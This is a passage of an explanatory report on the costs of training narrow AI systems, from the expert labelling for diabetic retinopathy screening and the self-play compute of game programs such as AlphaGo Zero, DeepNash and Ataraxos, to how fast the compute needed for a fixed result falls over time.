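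The ophthalmologists often disagreed. On images needing referral, their average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight agreed on only 19.6% of them. If "agreement" means the share who sided with the majority, a typical ophthalmologist caught about 78% of the images that the majority judged to need referral, fewer than the program did. This comparison favors the ophthalmologists, because each one's vote helped decide the right answer. It also can't show that a program is more accurate than the majority vote, because that vote defines accuracy. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Rahimy, Karth and Peng, 2018) used a consensus that retinal specialists reached on each image, which made it possible to measure errors in majority votes too.

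### Half a million grades

Labeling the training data took far more work than the test. Google paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade 128,175 photographs, each of which was graded three to seven times. The graders averaged 9,774 photographs each, for a total of about 528,000 grades, or about four per photograph.

Gulshan and colleagues took a network already trained to classify ImageNet's objects and continued training it on retinal images, which was faster and gave better results than training from scratch. The final system averages the predictions of ten such networks.

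The retinal imaging paper gives no compute figure, so only a rough estimate is possible. Its network, Inception-v3, needs about 5.7 billion multiply-adds to process an image of the usual size. If the network's ImageNet training took 80 passes through the data, it used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training ten networks on about 104,000 retinal images would add between 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for 10 passes and 7 × 10¹⁸ for 200. The total is then between 4 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training on ImageNet's everyday photographs may account for much of it.

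### From the test set to the clinic

The scores above leave out 1,158 photographs, 12% of the larger test set, that were not clear enough to grade fully. When Gulshan and colleagues included these and counted unreadable images as needing referral, specificity at the first threshold fell from 98.1% to 93.8%. A clinic has to deal with every patient, so the second figure is closer to the specificity it would get.

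Poor photographs were a problem in practice. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system in eleven clinics in Thailand, and found that working conditions affected its performance. The system struggled with low-quality images and slow internet connections, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. It was supposed to give patients a result within ten minutes, instead of the up to ten weeks they could otherwise wait.

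The software's accuracy held up better than the arrangements for using it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm caught 97% of the cases needing referral, with a specificity of 96%, while the graders caught 74%, with a specificity of 98%. That study used only images clear enough to grade. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested a system on patients as they came in between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease.

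Regulators have since let such systems work alone. *MultiRetNet* reports that IDx-DR, the first of these to be approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its trial, and that programs already screen patients in real clinics. Passing the test in 2016 was therefore an early step towards clinical use, and fieldwork, trials and approval added to the training costs given here.

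### The price of a label

The three tasks needed a similar amount of computation to face verification. Most of the first systems to reach the human baseline combined several networks, and each system's final runs would cost less than $1,000 at current rental prices. The table compares these systems with DeepFace. It gives estimated labelling times in working years of 2,000 hours, and for DeepFace it counts only the photographs in the main training set.

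| Task | Labelled data | Labelling time | Labellers | Final-run compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification (DeepFace) | 4.4 million photographs | 7–12 years | not stated | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Image classification | 1.2 million photographs | about 1 year | online workers | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Speech recognition | 2,000 hours | up to 12–14 years | transcribers | 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Retinopathy | 128,175 photographs | 2–4 years | ophthalmologists | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

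The ImageNet figure uses the labelling rate from the project's original plan and is probably too low. The speech figure assumes that all 2,000 hours got the careful transcription IBM paid for. Xiong and colleagues say that transcribers followed quicker guidelines for most of the training data, so the true figure is lower. The retinopathy figure assumes 30 to 60 seconds per grade, because Gulshan and colleagues report neither the time nor the pay.

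The labelling times differ by roughly a factor of ten, much less than the numbers of labelled items do. The hourly rate sets retinopathy apart. If ophthalmologists earned $100 to $150 an hour, the 528,000 grades cost between $440,000 and $1.3 million, or about $3.40 to $10 per photograph. Kumar and colleagues paid online workers about four cents for each usable face label. An expert label would cost roughly 90 to 260 times as much, partly because of the higher wage and partly because each photograph needed several opinions.

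Google could probably have bought fewer grades. In tests with smaller training sets, accuracy levelled off at around 60,000 images, and extra grades per training image brought no improvement. Extra grades did help in the tuning set, the 24,360 photographs the team used to adjust the system, where performance fell by 36% with only one grade per image. One grade for each of 60,000 training images and 4.5 for each tuning image would make about 170,000 grades, a third of what Google paid for. But the researchers tested the two savings separately, so the combination might have worked less well.

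Even the full half a million grades are few compared with the grading that such a program could take over. England's screening programme examined 2.2 million people in 2017–18, and up to three trained graders looked at each person's photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. At one grade per person, England's graders would produce 528,000 grades in about three months.

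## What did it take in games, and how does machine practice compare with human practice?

Google needed half a million grades from ophthalmologists because a photograph of a retina doesn't come with a diagnosis. In a game, the rules determine who won, so a program can play against copies of itself (self-play) and get new labelled examples from every finished game without human labelling. The developer pays for computation instead, which has cost from under $200 to millions of dollars for the best-known game programs.

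### How a program learns from its own games

AlphaGo Zero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned Go without human games, starting from the rules and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, mostly those the network rates highly, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. After the game, the program labels each position with the moves the search favoured and the eventual winner, and training shifts the network's outputs towards these labels. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, so the labels improve too.

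Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that the largest version played 29 million games in 40 days. They describe the network well enough for a count. It has about 80 convolutional layers, each with 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 at the 361 points of the board, so one look at a position takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. If a game lasts 200 moves, self-play took

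29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Adjusting the parameters took only about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because training used 6.3 billion positions, each requiring three times as much computation as evaluating a position once. Producing the labels therefore took nearly 500 times as much computation as learning from them. At the rental prices used for DeepFace, the whole run would cost about $720,000 today, or 2.5 cents a game. Each game provides labels for about 200 positions, while Kumar and colleagues paid about four cents for one usable face label.

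Many other game programs do without search in training. They learn from the advantage of each move, which in its simplest form is

advantage = reward from the move + value of the new position − value of the old position,

where the values are the network's own estimates of how the game will go. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative one less likely. In most games the only real reward comes at the end, so early in training the program has very little to go on.

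Self-play can also cycle between strategies without improving. A program that plays only its current self may learn to beat that version and forget how to beat an older one, like a player switching endlessly between rock, paper and scissors. To avoid this, OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, played some of its games against its own past versions. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained in a league of twelve learning agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

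### Five programs and their bills

| Program | Practice | Computation | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | 29 million games | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Indirect: won 89 of 100 games against a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 |
| Pluribus (six-player poker, 2019) | – | 12,400 processor core-hours, under 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
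| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | about 45,000 years | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, excluding the playing of the games | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II, 2019) | 971,000 human games, then about 13,000 years | roughly 5 to 9 × 10²² FLOP | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |
| DeepNash (Stratego, 2022) | about 5.5 billion games | cost in the millions of dollars | Third on a public site |

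The FLOP figures are not equally reliable. Berner and colleagues published the figure for OpenAI Five. The AlphaStar figure is an estimate from the hardware in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which reports 32 of Google's TPU chips per agent for 44 days. The estimate assumes twelve agents and a utilisation of 30 to 50%. The Pluribus figure is an upper limit, calculated as the most arithmetic possible in 12,400 core-hours at the processor speed used to check DeepFace.

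Pluribus was far cheaper to train than the other systems. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that training took eight days on one server and would cost about $144 at cloud prices. Because a hand of poker is short and the developers treated similar hands and similar bets as the same, a rough strategy for the whole game fit in a table of manageable size. Pluribus then refined this strategy by searching during play, using two ordinary processors. Much of its strength comes from this test-time compute, which the $144 does not include.

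The results also have limits. OpenAI Five's matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. AlphaStar reached the top league and ranked above 99.8% of players, but that is a weaker result than beating a world champion. AlphaGo Zero never played an official match against a person.

OpenAI also came close to measuring the time and computation needed to repeat its result. After the original ten-month run, it trained a new program from scratch in two months, using about a fifth of the computation. The new program won 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions.

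### DeepNash and the hidden pieces

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues put the number of possible lines of play at about 10⁵³⁵, or 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go.

Stratego's hidden ranks cause more trouble than its size. A Go program can search forward from the position on the board, but a Stratego program has only part of the position to work from. The value of a move also depends on what the opponent believes, since a weak piece that advances boldly may pass for a strong one. A player who always bluffs in the same situation becomes predictable, so a good player has to vary its choices at random. DeepMind (2022) concluded that search could not be scaled up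 to Stratego, so DeepNash's network chose each move without it.

DeepMind instead focused on making self-play converge. Its training method penalised the program for drifting from a fixed reference strategy, which stopped the circling. Once learning converged, the developers made the resulting strategy the new reference and trained again. In theory, the successive references approach a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the network had separate outputs for valuing a position, arranging the pieces, picking a piece and moving it.

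DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking. Perolat and colleagues described this as human expert level. But *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) counts Stratego as the one classical game in which AI had not reached the level of the top humans despite training budgets in the millions of dollars.

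### Ataraxos

Their own program, Ataraxos, did reach it, for what they call "merely a few thousand dollars". Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) puts the computation at under $8,000. If the earlier attempt cost $2 million, the low end of "millions", Ataraxos cost at most 1/250 as much. At $2 per chip-hour, $8,000 buys 4,000 hours on an H100-class chip, or about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 25% utilisation. AlphaGo Zero used around 90 times as much compute. The $8,000 covers only computation. It would pay one of the mango-grading engineers for less than three weeks, so staff time must have been the larger part of the first-time cost.

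Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost one and drew four, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. If the two were equally strong, the program would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 tries. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 85%, almost the same as DeepNash's 84% on Gravon, but it was playing possibly the best player ever, while DeepNash was playing the site's ranked players.

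The format should have helped Niemeijer. He knew that Ataraxos would play one fixed strategy throughout the series and would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who also worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

The result came from several changes in method. The developers trained Ataraxos as a single learner playing against itself, with a mild penalty for abrupt changes of strategy. They credited much of the smoothness of training to how they gradually reduced both the size of each parameter change and the reward for trying varied moves. They trained only on the moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. The finished program used an average of the network's parameters over many recent rounds.

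The other large change was search, which chrisg777's online notes on the Ataraxos paper describe. A separate network generates guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program fills in the board with one guess, plays on for some moves using its usual strategy, and estimates its chance of winning from there. It repeats this with other guesses, averages the estimates for each move, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well while staying fairly close to the original strategy. The guesses let the program examine many complete positions even though it can't see the opponent's pieces, which DeepMind had thought impractical. This moves computation from training to play, as it did with Pluribus.

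### What a faster simulator bought

Self-play takes little compute only if the games are fast to simulate. The best measurements of how much simulation speed matters come from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a grid, see only the squares near their own, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough by Matej Straka, a doctoral student in Prague, describes two programs he built for the game. The second borrowed several techniques from Ataraxos.

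The first program's simulator ran on CPUs at about 3,500 steps a second, which left the GPU mostly idle. A random player on a full-size board almost never finds the enemy base, so at that speed random play would have produced very few wins to learn from. Straka therefore first trained the program to imitate human play, using 16,320 games between strong players with about nine million moves in total. Imitation alone took it to roughly the top 150 on the public ladder.

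Plain self-play took the program into the top 100, but it got stuck in one aggressive style that good defenders could beat. Training against a small pool of its past versions and adding reward shaping lifted it to the top 25. Reward shaping gives a bonus after each move equal to the change in a score for land, army and castles. These bonuses cancel out over a whole game, so in principle they change how fast a program learns but not which strategy is best.

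For the second program, Straka rewrote the simulator to run tens of thousands of games at once on a graphics chip. The walkthrough reports a speed of about 50 million steps a second, a 10,000-fold gain. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives a more careful measurement of 42.8 million steps a second on one chip, which is 4,900 times the old simulator's best speed on a 64-thread processor. The new code was 78 times faster than the old on that same processor, and moving it to the graphics chip made it about 63 times faster again.

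Because each game took so little compute, Straka dropped the human games, the shaping and the pool. To get learning started, Straka placed the two bases only 2 to 6 squares apart, then increased the distance to the normal 17 or more as the program improved. Training took seven days on four Nvidia H200 chips, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

The walkthrough gives a total of 260 billion timesteps of training, some 1,800 times the first program's practice. The published settings suggest fewer. About 262,000 moves per round for 39,000 rounds makes 10 billion, and counting each of the four chips and both players separately raises that to only about 80 billion. Even if 260 billion is right, the new simulator could produce that many steps in under two hours, while the old one would have needed more than two years. Nearly all of the seven days therefore went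 on running and adjusting the network, so a still faster simulator would have saved almost no time.

The program came first in all ten weekly standings of its two-month trial. Straka and Schmid (2026) report that the ladder had over 5,000 players. The program beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Each turn lasts half a second, so quick reactions may explain part of the margin. By the time Straka published the walkthrough, the program had fallen to second, and he notes that others were building on his published simulator and agent.

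Straka and colleagues also tested some of the ingredients separately. They used Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

- Training on only the largest advantages put programs 150 to 250 points ahead after 24 hours on one chip. The filter mostly discards moves from games that were already decided. With the strictest filter, which kept a quarter of the moves, the program got through twice as many rounds in the same time.
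- Averaging the parameters was worth 65 points on average after the early rounds, and 32 by the end. It costs almost nothing.
- Reward shaping gave a lead of 150 points after a day, but only 90 after two. The walkthrough reports a different pattern, with shaping slower from the start, but the paper's test is the more careful one, with four runs for each condition.

The shaping result fits the history of the two programs. Human knowledge helped most when games were scarce, and it gradually became unnecessary as simulation made them plentiful. The second program still contains some human knowledge, since Straka chose by hand which facts about earlier turns the network should remember.

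### Practice measured in careers

AlphaGo Zero's full run was 29 million games of Go, equal to about 400 careers for a professional who plays five games a day, every day, for 40 years. That schedule adds up to 73,000 games per career, a generous allowance given that most professionals' official games number in the hundreds or low thousands.

AlphaGo Zero needed fewer games to reach human level. In a shorter run of three days and 4.9 million games, it took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. By then it had played perhaps 2.5 million games, as many as 34 human careers.

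The other programs did much worse on this measure. DeepNash's 5.5 billion games would fill 75,000 such careers. A Dota professional with 20,000 hours of play has played for a little over two years in total, so OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play equal nearly 20,000 careers.

The number of games is a poor measure of practice, because programs examine different numbers of positions per game. AlphaGo Zero examined 1,600 continuations before each move, and some nine trillion positions over its full run. DeepNash examined one position per move, or about two trillion in total if a Stratego game takes 400 moves. It therefore played 190 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero but examined about a quarter as many positions. A program that examines more positions per game needs fewer games, and presumably the same is partly true of people who think harder about each game.

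### Two hours of Atari

Researchers have also limited how much practice a program gets. The usual test, Atari 100k, covers 26 old video games and allows a program 100,000 actions in each, which is just under two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the performance of a professional games tester is 100%. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, roughly as long as the program gets. The tester's scores are well below those of expert players.

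*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test. Its program, SimPLe, learned to predict the next screen and then practised on its own predictions. EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), was the first to outscore the human tester on the median game. BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), uses a larger network and no search. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved on EfficientZero.

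| Program | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |

The median is the better guide, because a machine can score many times the human total in a few games, and those scores pull up the mean. A median of 109% means that the program scored below the tester in many of the 26 games. TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-Based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025), is newer but averages 162% without search, which is below the best score in the table.

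DQN, the DeepMind program that made Atari a standard test in 2015, trained for about 38 days of continuous play on each game. Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with 1/500 of the data. Sample efficiency, or how little practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, had improved about 500-fold in six years.

The programs used computation to practice extensively beyond their two hours of play. EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts what each button will do, and searches ahead in that model before it acts. BBF reuses its old experience. It makes eight updates per action, each using 32 remembered moments, so it trains on the average moment about 256 times.

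### Do machines really need more examples than people?

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines need far more practice than people, citing DQN as an example. DQN trained for about 924 hours on each game, while the human tester trained for two. The same complaint is common outside games. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers of self-driving cars have collected many millions of miles of driving. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while large language models train on tens of trillions.

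The reply is that none of these people started from nothing. The teenager has spent about 17 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians want and how to move their own body through space, using a brain already shaped by evolution. On this view, it is fair to compare a person with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a broad range of other material, rather than with a network that has random parameters.

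*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. The researchers redrew a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and monsters became plain blocks, distracting objects filled the screen, and textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original in under two minutes. When the main visual cues were masked together, they needed more than 20 minutes, and many explored almost at random. Removing most of these cues made little difference to a learning program, which had never used them.

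The knowledge people brought to the game therefore made them at least ten times faster. The full contribution of earlier learning is probably larger, because even in the masked version people still had much to draw on, such as ordinary vision and the expectation that objects persist.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program with built-in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did, which supports the idea that starting assumptions account for much of how quickly a player learns. But the program received its games as lists of objects rather than pixels, so it skipped part of the problem that a neural network has to solve.

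On Atari games, EfficientZero started from random parameters and matched a human tester given the same two hours of practice, so a lack of prior knowledge can't fully explain why DQN took 924 hours. Most of that gap came from the method, so DQN's training time isn't evidence of how much practice machines need in general.

Earlier training helps when it resembles the task. Straka's first program went from random moves to the top 150 by copying 16,320 games. AlphaStar ranked above 84% of players after training on human replays alone. At ten minutes a game, those 971,000 replays contain about 18 years of play, compared with roughly 13,000 years in the self-play that followed. But both programs learned from other people's games of the same kind, whereas a teenager learning to drive has never driven before. The claim about pretrained models is that broad experience would help as much as experience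 of the task itself.

Critics answer that nobody has shown this for driving. They argue that if a known learning method could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos and exploring simulated worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours, some company would surely have used it by now. Defenders reply that such a model might be far too large for a car's computer, and that some of the missing ideas concern how to keep learning after training ends. Both could be true. The lack of a working system is evidence against current methods, but only weak evidence of how far they fall short.

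The volume of sensory experience can't explain much of human learning speed. Vision supplies most of the raw data that reaches the brain, yet people blind from birth become just as competent at everything that doesn't need sight. Inherited structure may explain more, but evolution can't have prepared anyone for Stratego, and the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little to store a trained brain connection by connection.

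Some of the disagreement is about what counts as practice. Go's rules are fully known, so all 29 million of AlphaGo Zero's games took place inside computers. One could call those games thinking rather than experience, in which case the program reached superhuman level with no experience. The number of games still matters for understanding how it learned, but what it would take to learn a different task depends on whether that task can be simulated.

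The comparison with human practice has practical consequences. Ataraxos's developers could buy all the practice it needed for $8,000. A robot that had to make DeepNash's 5.5 billion attempts in the real world, at ten seconds each, would need more than 1,700 years, and a thousand robots would need nearly two years. Some forecasting surveys account for this difference by asking when a program will match people after only as much practice as a person gets. AlphaGo Zero and DeepNash would not meet that standard, but EfficientZero met it in about half of its 26 games.

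## How fast does the cost fall once a result has been reached?

The cost of training a strong Stratego program fell from millions of dollars to under $8,000 in about three years, and the cheaper program also played better. Few other tasks have such a record, because researchers who reach a score usually move on to a harder task and rarely publish the cheapest way to repeat the old result. The best measurements come from image classification and language modelling. Central estimates of how fast the necessary compute falls range from 1.7-fold to 10-fold a year. Over five years, the lower rate cuts the compute about 14-fold and the higher rate cuts it 100,000-fold.

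### Retraining networks to an old score

Researchers measure the fall by fixing a score and looking for the least compute that reaches it with each year's methods. The rate at which this minimum falls is the rate of algorithmic progress. Counting FLOP instead of dollars excludes the effect of cheaper chips.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet. Papers on those networks gave their final accuracy but not how much training each had needed to pass AlexNet, so Hernandez and Brown trained the networks again, using public code and mostly its default settings. They counted the training operations each network needed to match the top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, which was 79.1%. For EfficientNet, the newest network, they got the figures from its developers.

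By 2019, reaching AlexNet's score took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The table lists the networks that held the record for efficiency and splits each saving into two parts.

| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
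| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed one-eleventh as many passes through the training data as AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute. The ShuffleNets reduced compute mostly by doing less arithmetic per image.

The total reduction depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the reduction 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the size of the parameter changes smoothly during training instead of in steps, which often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient. But the rate was similar for a harder target. Matching ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, took a tenth as much compute four years later,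 a halving every 17 months. The compute needed for machine translation fell faster, by a factor of 61 in three years.

### Separating better methods from more compute

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, worked from published ImageNet results instead of retraining anything. Newer networks usually have better designs and also more compute, and sometimes more training images, so a statistical model has to separate the three. Theirs is

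accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C rises with the logarithm of training compute and with the year of publication. D rises with the logarithm of the number of training images and, again, with the year. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of data holds accuracy down however much compute there is, and the reverse.

The effect of the year on C measures compute-saving progress. Each year raises C by 0.159, and halving the compute lowers it by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, so better methods make up for a halving in about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to many random resamples of the data, the average estimate was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Data-saving progress was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

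That second finding probably has more to do with ImageNet than with data in general. Many ImageNet networks train on the same images, so the model has little variation in training data to learn from. In face verification, the number of photographs used to reach a human-level score fell from 4.4 million to about 200,000 within a year.

The halving time also depends on the score. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model it is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% on the first answer, 5.4 months for 84%, and less than a month for 88%. Nearly all of the variation is at the highest scores. An old design can reach an easy score with somewhat more compute, but it may never reach a very hard one, and then the saving has no limit. Forecasters can reasonably use these rates for middling scores, but the rates are of little use for recent records.

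### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia and newspaper text. Its statistical model splits the error into a part that shrinks with more parameters and a part that shrinks with more training text, and lets both parts shrink further each year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

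Most language benchmarks don't last long enough for this, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using models that had taken several of the same tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used families of models that share methods and data and differ in size. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the leading ones it rose by 0.297 a year. The last step is to ask how much extra compute would have raised capability by the same amount:

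e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year. Small errors in k change this estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4, while the LLaMA 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. Each family has only four models. With these uncertainties included, the factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

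### Why the estimates disagree

A 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI reviews these and other estimates for language models. Together, the estimates' error bars range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. The post's author, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
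|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, AlexNet's score | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 3× | 1.8–6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI's review | All training of language models | 10× | 2–50× |

The main obstacle to measuring how fast compute requirements fall is a lack of data. Developers seldom publish their compute, so a trend line for one level of capability may rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend line through these two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold each month, or about 240 million-fold a year, which is implausible.

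Statistical models avoid such absurdities but need assumptions. Several assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, these models can't separate the effect of compute on scores from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the 2024 estimate, argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

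Better data may also account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. One way to improve the data is distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

These problems affect image classification less, because most networks are trained on the same public images and anyone can count the operations. Its slower rates are therefore better measured.

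### Do small networks get the same savings?

Over about a decade, the 2024 rate for language models compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Ho and colleagues warned that they had seen no gain that large in their data, and that it might not apply to very small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for its possible sources. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

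The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to 29-fold at a lower target error, because an LSTM improves less with each increase in compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, the total reduction in compute since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reduction may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from ten years of Moore's law (a doubling every two years).

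The large-scale figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest of these experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change in the return to compute among models released since late 2022. The two results are compatible, because both changes that Gundlach and colleagues single out came before then.

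Most of the narrow systems covered so far are small by these standards. One DeepFace network took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and the six networks that first matched the human annotator on ImageNet took 9 × 10¹⁹, but AlphaGo Zero took about 3 × 10²³. A straight line on logarithmic axes between Gundlach and colleagues' two totals gives a reduction in compute of about 80-fold over 11 years at AlexNet's size, or a factor of 1.5 a year. This estimate is crude and based on language results, but it is close to the factor of 1.7 a year that Hernandez and Brown measured on image networks of that size.

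Face verification fits too, though two systems are limited evidence. Two years after DeepFace, a smaller network by Chen and colleagues slightly beat the LFW score of DeepFace's ensemble. Estimates for the two systems imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 a year. So for a small image network, a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5 a year seems a safer assumption than the 6 or 10 estimated for leading language models.

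The cost of training small networks can fall much faster when people work on reducing it. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time about fivefold a year on the same chips, though some of that came from keeping the chips busier, which saves time but not FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs but suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might develop better methods for small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Costs for narrow tasks may have fallen slowly partly because few people are trying to make old results cheaper to reproduce.

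### Cheaper chips and cheaper methods together

In dollars, the repeat cost of a training run falls for two reasons:

cost of the run = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar.

Better methods shrink the first number and cheaper chips raise the second, so the two gains multiply.

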